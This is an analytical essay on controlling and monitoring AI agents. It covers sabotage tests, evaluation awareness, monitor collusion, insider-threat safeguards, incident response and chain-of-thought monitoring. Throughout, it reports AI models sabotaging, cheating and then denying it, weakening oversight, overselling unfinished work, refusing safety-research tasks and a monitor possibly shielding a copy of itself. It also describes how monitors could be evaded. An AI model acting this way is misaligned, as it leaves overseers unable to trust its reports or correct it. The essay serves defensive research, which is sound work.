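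Across the scenarios, making the environments more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage close to zero. This is good news about Gemini, but it is easy to overinterpret. Lindner and colleagues report the two changes together, so realism alone may not explain the whole drop. Removing a nudge can also remove the temptation to misbehave. A threat to delete the model is the sort of thing that would provoke an AI that wanted to survive, and an agent might one day read a similar threat in a real company's email.

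A commenter on the post asked whether the result was mostly about trigger phrases. One of the researchers replied that depending too heavily on such phrases is effectively a misalignment problem, because people won't manage to avoid all of them. This seems right for accidents, but for control it still matters whether the bad behaviour is scattered and uncoordinated or serves a consistent aim. The spreadsheet experiment suggests it is scattered and uncoordinated.

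Other tests have been similarly reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases, although two of the models often refused some of the work. Refusals are inconvenient for the company, and testers learn little from them about what the model would have done if it had accepted.

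To check whether such tests can catch even an obvious saboteur, Anthropic (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company without teaching them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless models. So a clean result is decent evidence that a model isn't openly working against its developer, but much weaker evidence that it isn't doing so secretly, which is the case control is meant to address.

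Tests can also miss failures that involve no concealment. The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from internal use in 2026 had failed in ways that none of its existing tests covered. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests using real conversations as a complement, partly because prompts that researchers write by hand can be narrow or unrepresentative. Real conversations should help with common problems, but they are less likely to contain the rare opportunity that a scheming model would act on.

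### When the model knows it is a test

Another weakness of hand-written prompts, which Sheahan and Carroll mention, is that a model may recognise them as tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it thinks somebody is grading it, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave when doing real work.

Models are now very good at telling tests from real deployment when asked directly. Every model in UK AISI's sabotage study could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data. In earlier work on three Anthropic models, UK AISI had made its tests considerably more realistic, and the models could not reliably distinguish real tasks from the same tasks run through its testing software. But the scenarios that mattered were the ones about safety, and the models could still recognise those to some extent.

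These figures probably overstate the problem. A model that compares two transcripts, knowing that one is a test, has a much easier job than an agent that meets a single odd situation during its work. One of the Gemini researchers made this point in reply to a commenter who raised the UK AISI result, and suggested treating the prompted figure as an upper limit. The lower limit is harder to find. Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but it may suspect a test without writing that down.

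Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* shows that models don't always behave better when they notice a test, contrary to what most people assume. Test results therefore may not even set a minimum for real misbehaviour. DeepMind's interpretability team ran Gemini through three sets of public test environments, one of which included preparing incomplete medical records for an audit. Another AI model then read Gemini's reasoning and judged what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in.

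Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a piece of fiction. In one run, it recognised an ethics test, wondered whether there was a trap, and manipulated the data anyway because it thought the puzzle was so clever. Google DeepMind did not show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. But if they did, the misbehaviour rate in a test could be either higher or lower than the rate in real use.

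The natural response is to make tests more realistic, which has helped somewhat. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised the rate at which audits passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8% on the paper's measure of realism. How often models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

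That last result suggests that unrealistic tests aren't always misleading. For ordinary cheating, the models seem to have behaved much the same whether or not the setting was convincing. But it would be risky to assume the same about sabotage, because a model planning sabotage would have far more reason to care whether anyone was watching.

Awareness of being tested undermines worst-case tests less, since the stand-in already has instructions to attack, but it can still distort the results. Phuong and colleagues worry that an untrusted model might realise it is producing examples for a safety test and attack differently from how it would in earnest. Testers could notice this while the model's reasoning is readable, but they say it is not clear how to avoid the problem once it no longer is.

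### Should strong models watch strong models?

A monitor could also behave well only in tests, so the original plan for control used models too weak to deceive anyone as monitors. According to *Back to Basics*, nearly all control methods still rely on a weaker, trusted monitor, and Shah and Flynn describe trusted AI systems as the supervisors at Google DeepMind.

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI, by contrast, was using frontier models to monitor its internal coding agents, and these monitors could read the agents' chains of thought, according to *ControlConf 2026*. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, identifies the monitor as GPT-5.4. That was among the company's most capable models, so it would have counted as untrusted under a strict reading of the original plan.

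The main reason to use a weak monitor is that it misses things because it doesn't understand them, not on purpose. The company can therefore test it on staged examples, count its mistakes and expect roughly the same performance on similar real cases. A strong monitor with hostile aims could flag every staged example and let the real attacks through. Under the worst-case assumption, a copy of the agent would be the worst monitor, because it would share the agent's goal.

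Weak monitors also have a big advantage as long as agents think in readable text. Phuong and colleagues note that if a misaligned model's reasoning is visible and unfiltered, a much less capable model can oversee it. Understanding a written plan to cause harm takes far less ability than inferring that plan from a thousand lines of code.

Researchers are also preparing for when this advantage disappears. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) builds on monitors that other researchers trained from openly available models, the smallest with about four billion parameters. These monitors receive only the messages and actions, because reasoning text and internal states may become unreliable in future models. Such a monitor needn't come from the same developer as the agent, so it is less likely to share the agent's tendencies.

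Shared habits can be a problem even when no model is scheming. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that they judge an action more favourably when it appears to be their own. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software problems and then rated whether the fixes were correct. When a model did the rating in a fresh conversation, it ranked a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in a later turn of the conversation in which it had written it, and to 89% when it rated the fix in the same reply.

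In another of their experiments, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Developers could easily miss this bias because it is weak or absent when a model rates work it didn't produce, and Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test monitors on fixed examples of such work.

This finding doesn't count against strong monitors in general, though. The 0.99 score came from fresh conversations, and just telling a model that it had written the code caused little bias. A company can avoid most of the problem by giving the monitor its own conversation instead of asking the agent to review itself. The experiment can't rule out that a monitor might recognise a copy's work and deliberately protect it, since none of these models appeared to be scheming.

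One reason to use strong monitors is that, at D4, an untrusted model can think of attacks that a trusted model cannot tell from normal work, even if the trusted model is trying to catch them. A copy of the agent knows what the agent knows and could in principle notice even a subtle attack. A more immediate reason is that most of what monitors catch today is not scheming, and the monitor that understands the work best is probably the best at catching mistakes and overeagerness.

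Defenders of strong monitors can also argue that collusion is harder than it sounds. A hostile monitor would have to recognise real attacks reliably and still work properly in tests, or the company would notice a problem. Redwood thinks copies of a model might need to be highly reliable to do this, and lists how close they are to that reliability as an open question. A monitor from a different model family could make collusion more difficult, though Phuong and colleagues say only that it could reduce the risk.

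Part of the disagreement disappears under Google DeepMind's definition of trust. If GPT-5.4's reasoning was readable and it rarely considered leaving things unflagged, Phuong and colleagues could have called it a trusted monitor, and OpenAI would have been following the original plan with a stronger model than expected. But this depends heavily on the written reasoning. Not flagging something is about the simplest form of sabotage, and a model might decide to do it without any visible reasoning.

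On present evidence, OpenAI's choice is sensible for the misbehaviour it is catching. But OpenAI should not count the same monitor as strong protection against a scheming model unless it has separate evidence that the monitor would report a copy of itself. A company that can afford two monitors could run a strong one alongside a weaker one that understands less but is more independent of the model being monitored. How much the weaker monitor adds depends on whether the two miss the same things.

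Several experiments would help to settle the matter:

- Researchers could run weak and strong monitors against the same attacks, from opponents at least as capable as the newest agents. If the weak monitors still caught nearly everything without reading any reasoning, the ability gap would matter less than defenders of strong monitors believe.
- A red team could control both the agent and the monitor, as Phuong and colleagues propose, and try to make them cooperate. Repeated failure by a skilled team would be the best evidence yet for strong monitors.
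- Testers could measure whether a monitor can tell staged attacks from real activity. If it can't, it has no way to save its dishonesty for the cases that count, and its test results should carry over to real use.

The last of these may be the most useful because so much else depends on it, but it is also where the trend looks worst. Models already recognise many safety tests when asked to. A company could still do better with monitors than with agents, since a monitor only reads transcripts and the company has plenty of real ones to build tests from.

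## Securing AI agents like employees who might do harm

Even a good monitor will miss some bad actions, so the harm an agent can do also depends on what it can access and how quickly the company can stop it. Companies have long had the same problem with employees who might do harm, whom security specialists call insider threats. A bank, for example, has to let administrators run its computers even though one of them might be stealing. It gives each person only the access the job requires, keeps records, watches for odd behaviour and withdraws access when something looks wrong.

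Phuong and colleagues build Google DeepMind's roadmap on this practice. Agents, like employees, need deep access to internal systems to be useful, so a company can't make them safe just by shutting them out. It has to give them access and judge from context whether what they are doing is legitimate.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued for much the same approach in an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella would treat every frontier model as an insider risk, whether or not its weights are public. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, but he doesn't claim that the models are malicious. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by putting the controls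 in software outside the model.

Google DeepMind is guarding against models it trained itself, while Nadella is mostly addressing companies that use other developers' models. He warned them not to simply rely on the developers' assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). These companies know even less about a model's motives than its developer does, so they may have more reason to treat it like an employee who might do harm. Microsoft also sells software for managing identities and access, so it has a commercial interest in companies reaching this conclusion.

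The best argument for this approach is that many of its protections work whatever the cause of the harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into careless or malicious users, models that do harm nobody asked for, and outside attackers. If a password never enters an agent's sandbox, the agent can't leak it in any of these cases. A company can therefore adopt this protection without first deciding whether models scheme, and it will be worth the money even if models never do.

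In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told it to send login details outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes couldn't catch this, because the request came from a legitimate user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

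### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between AI agents and human employees is how many of them might do harm. Phuong and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are malicious insiders, but if a company's main model were misaligned, nearly all of its agents could be misaligned. Many security rules assume that most people are honest. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous change works because a malicious employee would have to find an accomplice, but two copies of one model might share the same aim. Thousands or millions of copies could also have access, between them, to most of the company's systems, whereas a human thief usually has to search for a file and may leave traces.

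Agents also work much faster than the people who check them, so human review, approval by several people and human-led incident response could all become too slow or too expensive. Unlike a dishonest employee, an agent that obtains more computing power can run more copies of itself.

Deterrence is a less obvious problem. Many employees could steal trade secrets, and one reason they don't is that they might lose their jobs or be taken to court. A company can't count on such threats to restrain an agent, so it needs technical barriers where it used to rely on contracts.

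Some differences between AI agents and employees make agents easier to secure. A company can read much of an agent's reasoning, erase its memory and rerun an incident as often as it likes. It can also justify spending months testing one model, which it couldn't for one employee, because it learns something about every copy. Agents also don't resent having their work checked, so a company can impose delays that would damage the morale of human staff.

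The comparison with employees is therefore a good guide to which safeguards a company needs, but not to how much of each. A security team that extended its existing programme to agents without adjusting it would probably have too few automated checks and rely too much on second approvals.

### What each piece prevents and what it costs

Phuong and colleagues count five burdens of a safeguard: building it, maintaining it, the computing power it uses, any research it still needs, and slower work by the agents. These don't always go together, since some safeguards take a great deal of engineering but then hardly slow the work.

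If each agent has its own identity, the company can see which agent did what and withdraw that agent's access without locking out the engineer who started it. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's environment, and the agent receives a temporary credential with narrower permissions.

Permissions limit an agent to what its task requires. Kahn reports that Flynn can imagine an agent having access to a database for one task and losing it minutes later when it moves to another. People could not make that many access decisions, so Phuong and colleagues suggest that a trusted model grant routine requests and a human approve the sensitive ones. This system is complex to build, and it would slow developers down whenever it wrongly refused an honest request.

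Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, says in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if a monitoring model fails to flag problems because it is protecting its peer. This is a serious problem when a model grants an agent's permissions, but less serious for the fixed limits around an agent, which don't depend on a model's judgement.

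Sandboxes are the main example of such limits. They restrict how far damage can spread and help with detection, because an agent has to cross a boundary that the company can watch to affect anything outside. Phuong and colleagues would give each agent its own sandbox. Agents that can see internal code and documents would get an offline copy of the internet, while agents with live internet access would not see the internal material. They expect the slowdown from measures like these to be moderately small. This separation would probably affect engineers more if their tasks need both internal code and live web pages.

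Sandboxes can even save time. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still relied on asking users for permission, they approved about 93% of its requests. Anthropic found that users paid less attention as the requests piled up, although the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work mostly without asking, and the number of permission requests fell by 84%.

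Anthropic has also had trouble with isolation. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and left only the code that the agent executes in the virtual machine. The security software that business customers use to monitor their computers also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring.

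In another case, files could be sent out through a connection that the network rules allowed. The widely used isolation software worked, but a component Anthropic had written itself failed. This is a good reason for companies to use established security software where they can and to focus their testing on whatever they have to build.

Model weights need extra protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Keeping agents with internal access off the live internet removes an easy way to send the weights out. Phuong and colleagues would also restrict the most critical systems to people and trusted models, and let untrusted models in only under strict conditions, such as human involvement.

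For the most capable models, Phuong and colleagues would add strict control over the software around the weights. Only audited versions of the programs that run and monitor the model could be used, so that nobody could copy the agent software, remove the sandbox and run the result. A person might have to approve each change, which Phuong and colleagues think is feasible for systems that don't need to change quickly. But their list of things to protect includes the training data, code and settings of the next frontier model, which researchers are likely to change all the time. Approval would therefore delay some of the work that a company is most eager to speed up.

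Limits on computing resources are meant to stop an agent from starting unauthorised copies or giving itself more power. The roadmap's main tool is a central inventory of every running agent and every server that runs models, along with a way to trace the jobs each agent has started. Once the inventory exists, it needn't slow anyone down. A company could also give each agent a fixed computing budget, but research jobs vary so much in size that a budget loose enough to avoid interrupting legitimate experiments would leave room for a hidden job.

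Tamper-resistant logs let the company find out what happened, undo it and work out which agent was responsible, though they don't prevent harm directly. Constantin reports that Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence". The log has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to, so that the agent can't edit its own record. Logging slows agents down only slightly. But Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions trick an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request, so reviewers also need to know what the agent's task was.

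Blocking an action before it runs can prevent irreversible harm, but it is the measure most likely to slow the work, because the agent has to wait for a monitor's decision. Anthropic's automatic approval mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. The roadmap's target is to block over 99% of the most serious attacks, which are a different kind of behaviour, but the gap between the two figures suggests that much work remains.

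Phuong and colleagues argue that agents tolerate this sort of friction far better than people do. They are right about the agents, but the engineers waiting for the agents' results may be less patient, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to switch off the security measures its engineers complain about most.

### Matching the safeguards to the model

Few companies would want to pay for all of this for every model, so the roadmap uses two scales to set how much protection each model needs. The model's ability to evade detection, rated D1 to D4, determines how good the monitoring has to be. Its ability to carry out an attack determines its prevention and response level, R1 to R3.

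| Level | What the model could do | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Only minor damage that people can reverse | Review after the fact, starting with a sample and rising to about 99% of activity; investigation within a week at first, later within 24 hours |
| R2 | At least one severe harm, such as stealing weights, but its hacking skills don't exceed those of human experts helped by trusted models | Live blocking as well, with both kinds of monitoring covering over 99% of activity; isolation; agent permissions; trusted models that find and fix weaknesses |
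| R3 | At least one severe harm, with hacking skills that exceed those of the experts and their trusted models | Strict control over critical software; the ability to shut down any agent and all its jobs; limits on memory, running time and communication; untrusted models that help find weaknesses |

The roadmap's 15 measures cover detection, prevention and response. Some detection measures keep the agent from learning how the monitoring works. Measures from lower levels stay in place at higher ones, and a company may adopt a cheap measure early.

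A sample is enough at first because a model that keeps misbehaving will probably show up in it. Phuong and colleagues calculate that a monitor reading a random quarter of the activity has a 99% chance of reading at least one bad action once the model has made more than 15 attempts, since the chance of missing all 16 is 0.75^16, or about 0.01. But a monitor can read a bad action without recognising it. If it recognised only half of those it read, it would take about 35 attempts to have a 99% chance of recognising at least one. Missing the early attempts may be acceptable when people can reverse each one, but not when the first could permanently destroy something, which is why live blocking begins at R2.

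The step from R2 to R3 depends on whether the model is a better hacker than the security staff defending against it. At R2, the staff can search their own systems and expect to find most of the weaknesses the model would find. At R3, there may be weaknesses that only the model can find. One proposed response is to have the model search too, and to mix in cases where the company already knows the answer. If the model can't tell which cases are tests, it risks getting caught whenever it withholds a weakness. Phuong and colleagues would ideally deploy a new model only once it can break into at most about 1% of a sample of internal codebases. They describe their R3 suggestions as more speculative than the rest.

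A model can be high on one scale and low on the other. Suppose a company trains a model to find software flaws. Its reasoning is readable and it seldom mentions being watched, which puts it at D1. But it can work alone for days and finds weaknesses that the security team and its trusted models miss, which puts it at R3.

Harmful plans are easy to detect in this model because a trusted model can read its reasoning and flag them. The company therefore doesn't yet need fake opportunities to cause harm or tools that read internal states. On the other scale, the company needs nearly everything, including live blocking, agent permissions, sandboxes and a way to shut the model down. The readable reasoning makes some of these measures easier too, because a weak monitor can stop a command with only a slight delay once the agent has written down what the command is for.

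However, this cheap detection depends on the monitoring software, and a model at R3 is the most likely to find a flaw in it. The company should therefore spend heavily on protecting the monitor. Phuong and colleagues say that some of their more advanced measures would be unnecessary if reasoning were guaranteed to stay as transparent as it is today. Part of the company's spending at R3 is therefore a precaution in case it can't read a later version's reasoning.

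The R levels are harder to assign than the D levels. Phuong and colleagues say that measuring a model's attack ability is an open problem, and several of the tests they propose don't exist yet. One existing kind of test measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Frontier models had already reached the top of that scale at 50% reliability, so Phuong and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, such as 80%.

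The level can also change without a new model, because it depends on the access and supervision an agent has in practice. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. A company could move from R1 to R2 through a series of small, reasonable decisions, none of which triggers a review.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers don't disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, so outsiders can't easily tell how close any company is to 99% coverage. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out activity outside Claude Code and missed subagents, which an agent launches to do part of its work. Even a 1% gap is serious if it consists of one whole type of agent, because nobody will see what those agents do. If the unmonitored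 1% is a random selection, monitoring will still catch repeated misbehaviour.

The roadmap also relies heavily on detection, and Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are much harder to detect than others. An agent can quietly do poor safety research without crossing a boundary or using forbidden access, and the roadmap does not fully address this threat. Employers have a similar problem with staff who do less than they could, so the insider comparison offers little help here.

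### One million coding tasks

Google DeepMind's prototype monitor is the main evidence so far that part of the plan works at scale. It reviews the records of coding agents and passes suspicious findings to people, labelling each flagged event with a threat from the roadmap's list. Shah and Flynn say that analysing a million tasks helped the team move beyond simple keyword filters to more informative patterns of behaviour, and that these lessons informed the live monitor for Gemini Spark.

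It is useful to know that a company can review this much work and find problems worth fixing, but Shah and Flynn don't say how many events the system flagged, how serious those were or how often the human reviewers agreed. They attribute "the majority" of flagged events to misunderstanding or overeagerness, which could mean anywhere from 51% to 99%. They also don't say what share of Google's agent activity the million tasks represent.

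The prototype's recall is also unknown, because its flags don't show what it missed. It would be especially likely to miss a careful saboteur, so its findings are good evidence about common mistakes but weak evidence about deliberate sabotage, the rare case that control is mainly meant to address.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a much smaller sample of 8,600 real transcripts, but it does give rates. In 1.9% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, it found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. Another 1.8% had severe cases of overselling, in which the agent made misleading claims about its work, such as calling an unfinished task done. Google's agents may behave differently, but even at a tenth of the first rate, a million tasks would contain about 1,900 cases of weakened oversight. A small team could not investigate that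 many in depth, so the company needs a way to choose which alerts people should investigate.

### When an alert comes in

Phuong and colleagues propose alerting both the control team and the agent's user, unless the user already knows. The user knows what the agent was supposed to do and can help reverse the damage. The control team can investigate whether the model caused the damage on purpose and is likely to do it again. If only the user were alerted, the company might repair the same kind of damage many times without noticing a pattern.

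In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers control incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agents to take them. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

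By this definition, Claude's leak of login details in the phishing test would not count as a control incident, because Claude was following an attacker's instructions. The distinction is useful for understanding a model, but a response team can seldom make it in the first few minutes, so it makes more sense to stop the agent first and classify the incident later.

Deccan Chronicle reports that Nadella's version of an emergency brake lets someone with authority halt a model at any moment, even mid-task. Companies still have to decide who has that authority. Someone on duty should probably be able to pause a single job without asking anyone, since an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. Stopping every copy of a model is a much bigger decision. Restarting should need more agreement than stopping, because the people pressing for a restart are likely to be those who want their agents back.

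The company can stop an agent by ending its job, disabling the servers that run the model or withdrawing the agent's credentials. It must also stop any jobs the agent started. If one agent passes harmful instructions to others, the problem could spread quickly. Phuong and colleagues say that stopping only the affected agents would take much better tools than companies have today.

Shutdown becomes harder as a company depends more on the model. A company that relies on one model for nearly all its technical work might hesitate to switch it off even with good reason. OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of its long-running internal model is mildly encouraging. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who noted that the company took down "a well loved system" for more testing although this slowed its own work. Thezvi also reports that Sam Altman later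 told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was keeping a larger run on hold. These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept slower work, but OpenAI didn't have to make either one within minutes.

Once the agent has stopped, investigators need its logs and a copy of the situation it was in. They can rerun the incident in a sandbox, alter the model's internal states, and question the model directly to find out whether the behaviour was intentional and whether it persists under other conditions.

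They also have to handle the evidence carefully. After the phishing test, Anthropic staff shared the harmful prompt in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic then added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

AISI went through most of this process itself in 2026. During one of its tests of hacking ability, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, far beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI's job is to test AI systems, yet it made these changes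 only after an incident, so less specialised companies probably have similar gaps.

The US agencies recommend telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Nadella also wants companies to inform those affected. In Britain, much of this is still voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge during development, but that AISI isn't seeking to mandate requirements. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop among the gaps in regulation.

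Companies need to rehearse all this because a response can fail in ways that documents don't reveal. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring software worked quickly, but stopping the job took hours. Phuong and colleagues recommend regular shutdown drills of different sizes. They also suggest unannounced exercises in which an internal team tries to keep an unmonitored agent running for a sustained period, such as 24 hours. These exercises can expose gaps in an inventory of agents that looks complete.

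Drills interrupt people's work, and a large one could be expensive. The roadmap's tentative target is to shut down a rogue deployment within 24 hours, which is a long time for agents that work faster than people. That target is more understandable if the company first has to discover the deployment. For an agent it already knows about, a company should aim for minutes, and it can test in an afternoon whether it can act that quickly.

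## Monitoring actions, reasoning and internal states

A company can stop an agent within minutes only if a person or software has noticed that it is doing harm. Some researchers therefore think that control should start with preserving developers' ability to see what their models are doing. Without it, developers can't tell which permissions to withdraw, which incidents to investigate, or whether an earlier fix worked.

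AISI's Model Transparency team bases its work on this view. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made an early case for it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), arguing that readable reasoning is a rare opportunity for safety that developers could easily lose. The paper's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, companies that make many of the decisions that will determine whether reasoning stays readable.

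AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is different from the quality of the monitor, because a company can replace a poor monitor but has far fewer options if the model does its important thinking where no monitor can read it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so a decline would weaken the company's argument for continuing to train.

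### What a monitor can read

The most basic evidence is what an agent does: the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. If an agent deletes a folder, the deletion is evidence regardless of how the agent explains it. During one of UK AISI's hacking tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This triggered an ordinary security alert, which didn't depend on knowing what the model was thinking.

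Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum level of oversight. It works when the harmful act is obviously incriminating, but much less well when the harm looks like normal work, such as a subtle bug in a safety experiment. It also gives little idea of why the agent acted as it did.

An agent's chain of thought can reveal what it plans to do and why, sometimes before it acts. Models that cheat or sabotage often write openly about it, and Korbak and colleagues quote lines such as "Let's hack". Taylor and colleagues consider this text the most informative signal monitors currently have. It is also among the most persuasive evidence to show decision-makers, who can understand a sentence about sabotage even if they cannot follow the code.

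Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models reveal so much in their written reasoning, necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier models, which passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. Propensity is the tendency of models to write out their thinking even when they don't need to.

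A model's need to reason in text gives much better protection, but only against harms that take a lot of thinking. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms do. An agent that already has access to something irreplaceable may need hardly any reasoning to destroy it. Even on a hard task, a model could leave the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the text. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

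Monitors can also read a model's internal states, using activation probes that learn from examples. Probes could help catch deception because a model may be unable to deceive anyone without representing the deception internally, as Anthropic suggested in early work on probes. Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately given hidden bad behaviour, and trained them on small generic datasets containing nothing specific to those models. But a probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and it outputs a score without an explanation.

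Stored memory matters more as agents work for longer. Agents now keep notes and message each other mostly in text, so a reviewer can follow a plan that stretches over several sessions. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories as vectors (lists of numbers) or keep updating their weights between sessions. A reviewer could not read either. If the weights kept changing, an audit from last month would also describe a slightly different model.

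Finally, people can ask the model about its own behavior, but this has worked poorly so far. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A denial is therefore very weak evidence, though a confession is still useful. Researchers are trying to train models to be more forthcoming, but Taylor and colleagues describe most of this work as early-stage. Such training also can't help much with flaws the model isn't aware of.

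Monitoring a model's actions and reasoning together is more useful than the weaknesses of each suggest. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that if nobody read a model's reasoning, it could think at length about how to make a harmful act look innocent. If nobody checked its actions, it could do the harm crudely, without planning. To evade a monitor that reads both, the model needs a subtle plan that it can work out without writing it down.

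### Ten thousand flags and ninety real cases

Suppose a company's agents complete one million tasks, 100 of which are harmful. Its monitor has 90% recall, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless tasks, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Because harmless tasks are so much more common, fewer than 1% of the monitor's 10,089 flags are for harmful tasks.

If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, checking all the flags would take about 1,680 hours. A company that ran this many tasks every day would need about 210 people to check flags full-time. Each would see more than a hundred false alarms for every real case, and their attention would probably wander, as it did among the Claude Code users who approved nearly every request.

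The company could raise the monitor's threshold for flagging tasks, but then the monitor would miss more of the harmful ones. A better solution is to put a second, more careful reviewer between the monitor and the people. The table compares three arrangements, assuming the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's.

| Arrangement | Flags that reach people | Real cases among them | Harmful tasks missed |
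|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor (90% recall, 1% false alarms) | 10,089 | 90 | 10 |
| Two monitors in a row, each as good as that one | 181 | 81 | 19 |
| A broad first monitor (99% recall, 5% false alarms), then a careful one (95% recall, 0.5% false alarms) | 344 | 94 | 6 |

The careful reviewer has to read only the roughly 50,000 tasks that the broad first monitor flags, so the company can spend far more on each one. People then receive a manageable number of tasks, which include more of the real cases than the single monitor would have sent them. The first stage should therefore be cheap to run and flag tasks readily, even though the number of flags makes it look worse than the original monitor. The later stages should provide the accuracy.

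In practice the mistakes would be related. Two models may flag the same harmless command, so people would get more false alarms than the table shows. The numbers also depend on the company knowing its monitor's recall, and measuring that requires a collection of bad actions found by other means. When UK AISI counted cheating attempts, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples people had identified by hand. The monitor might still have missed some attempts, so UK AISI describes its counts as lower bounds.

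### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI added stages to its monitoring during 2026. In March, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), its monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI had four automated layers before human review, numbered 0 to 3 in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

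Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A probe reuses numbers that the agent's model has already computed, so it takes very little extra compute, even on a huge volume of activity. This makes it well suited to be the broad first monitor in the table.

Layer 1 is a reviewing model. Unlike a probe, it can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for, and can explain why it flagged something. It takes more compute than a probe because it has to read the text, which may run to millions of words for a long task.

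Layer 2 is an investigative agent. Unlike a reviewer, which judges only the record in front of it, the agent can look for more evidence. For example, if a transcript shows that a folder disappeared, the agent could check whether anyone else was using the folder and whether the user had mentioned elsewhere that they were deleting it. This layer should rule out many false alarms, because an action that looks alarming by itself often has an ordinary explanation.

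Layer 3 is automated investigation. At this layer it becomes practical for a company to treat a case as a possible incident and look beyond the original run, for instance by checking whether other copies of the model have done the same thing. People then decide how to respond. OpenAI wants them to be able to step in before an incident escalates, so the earlier layers have to be quick as well as accurate.

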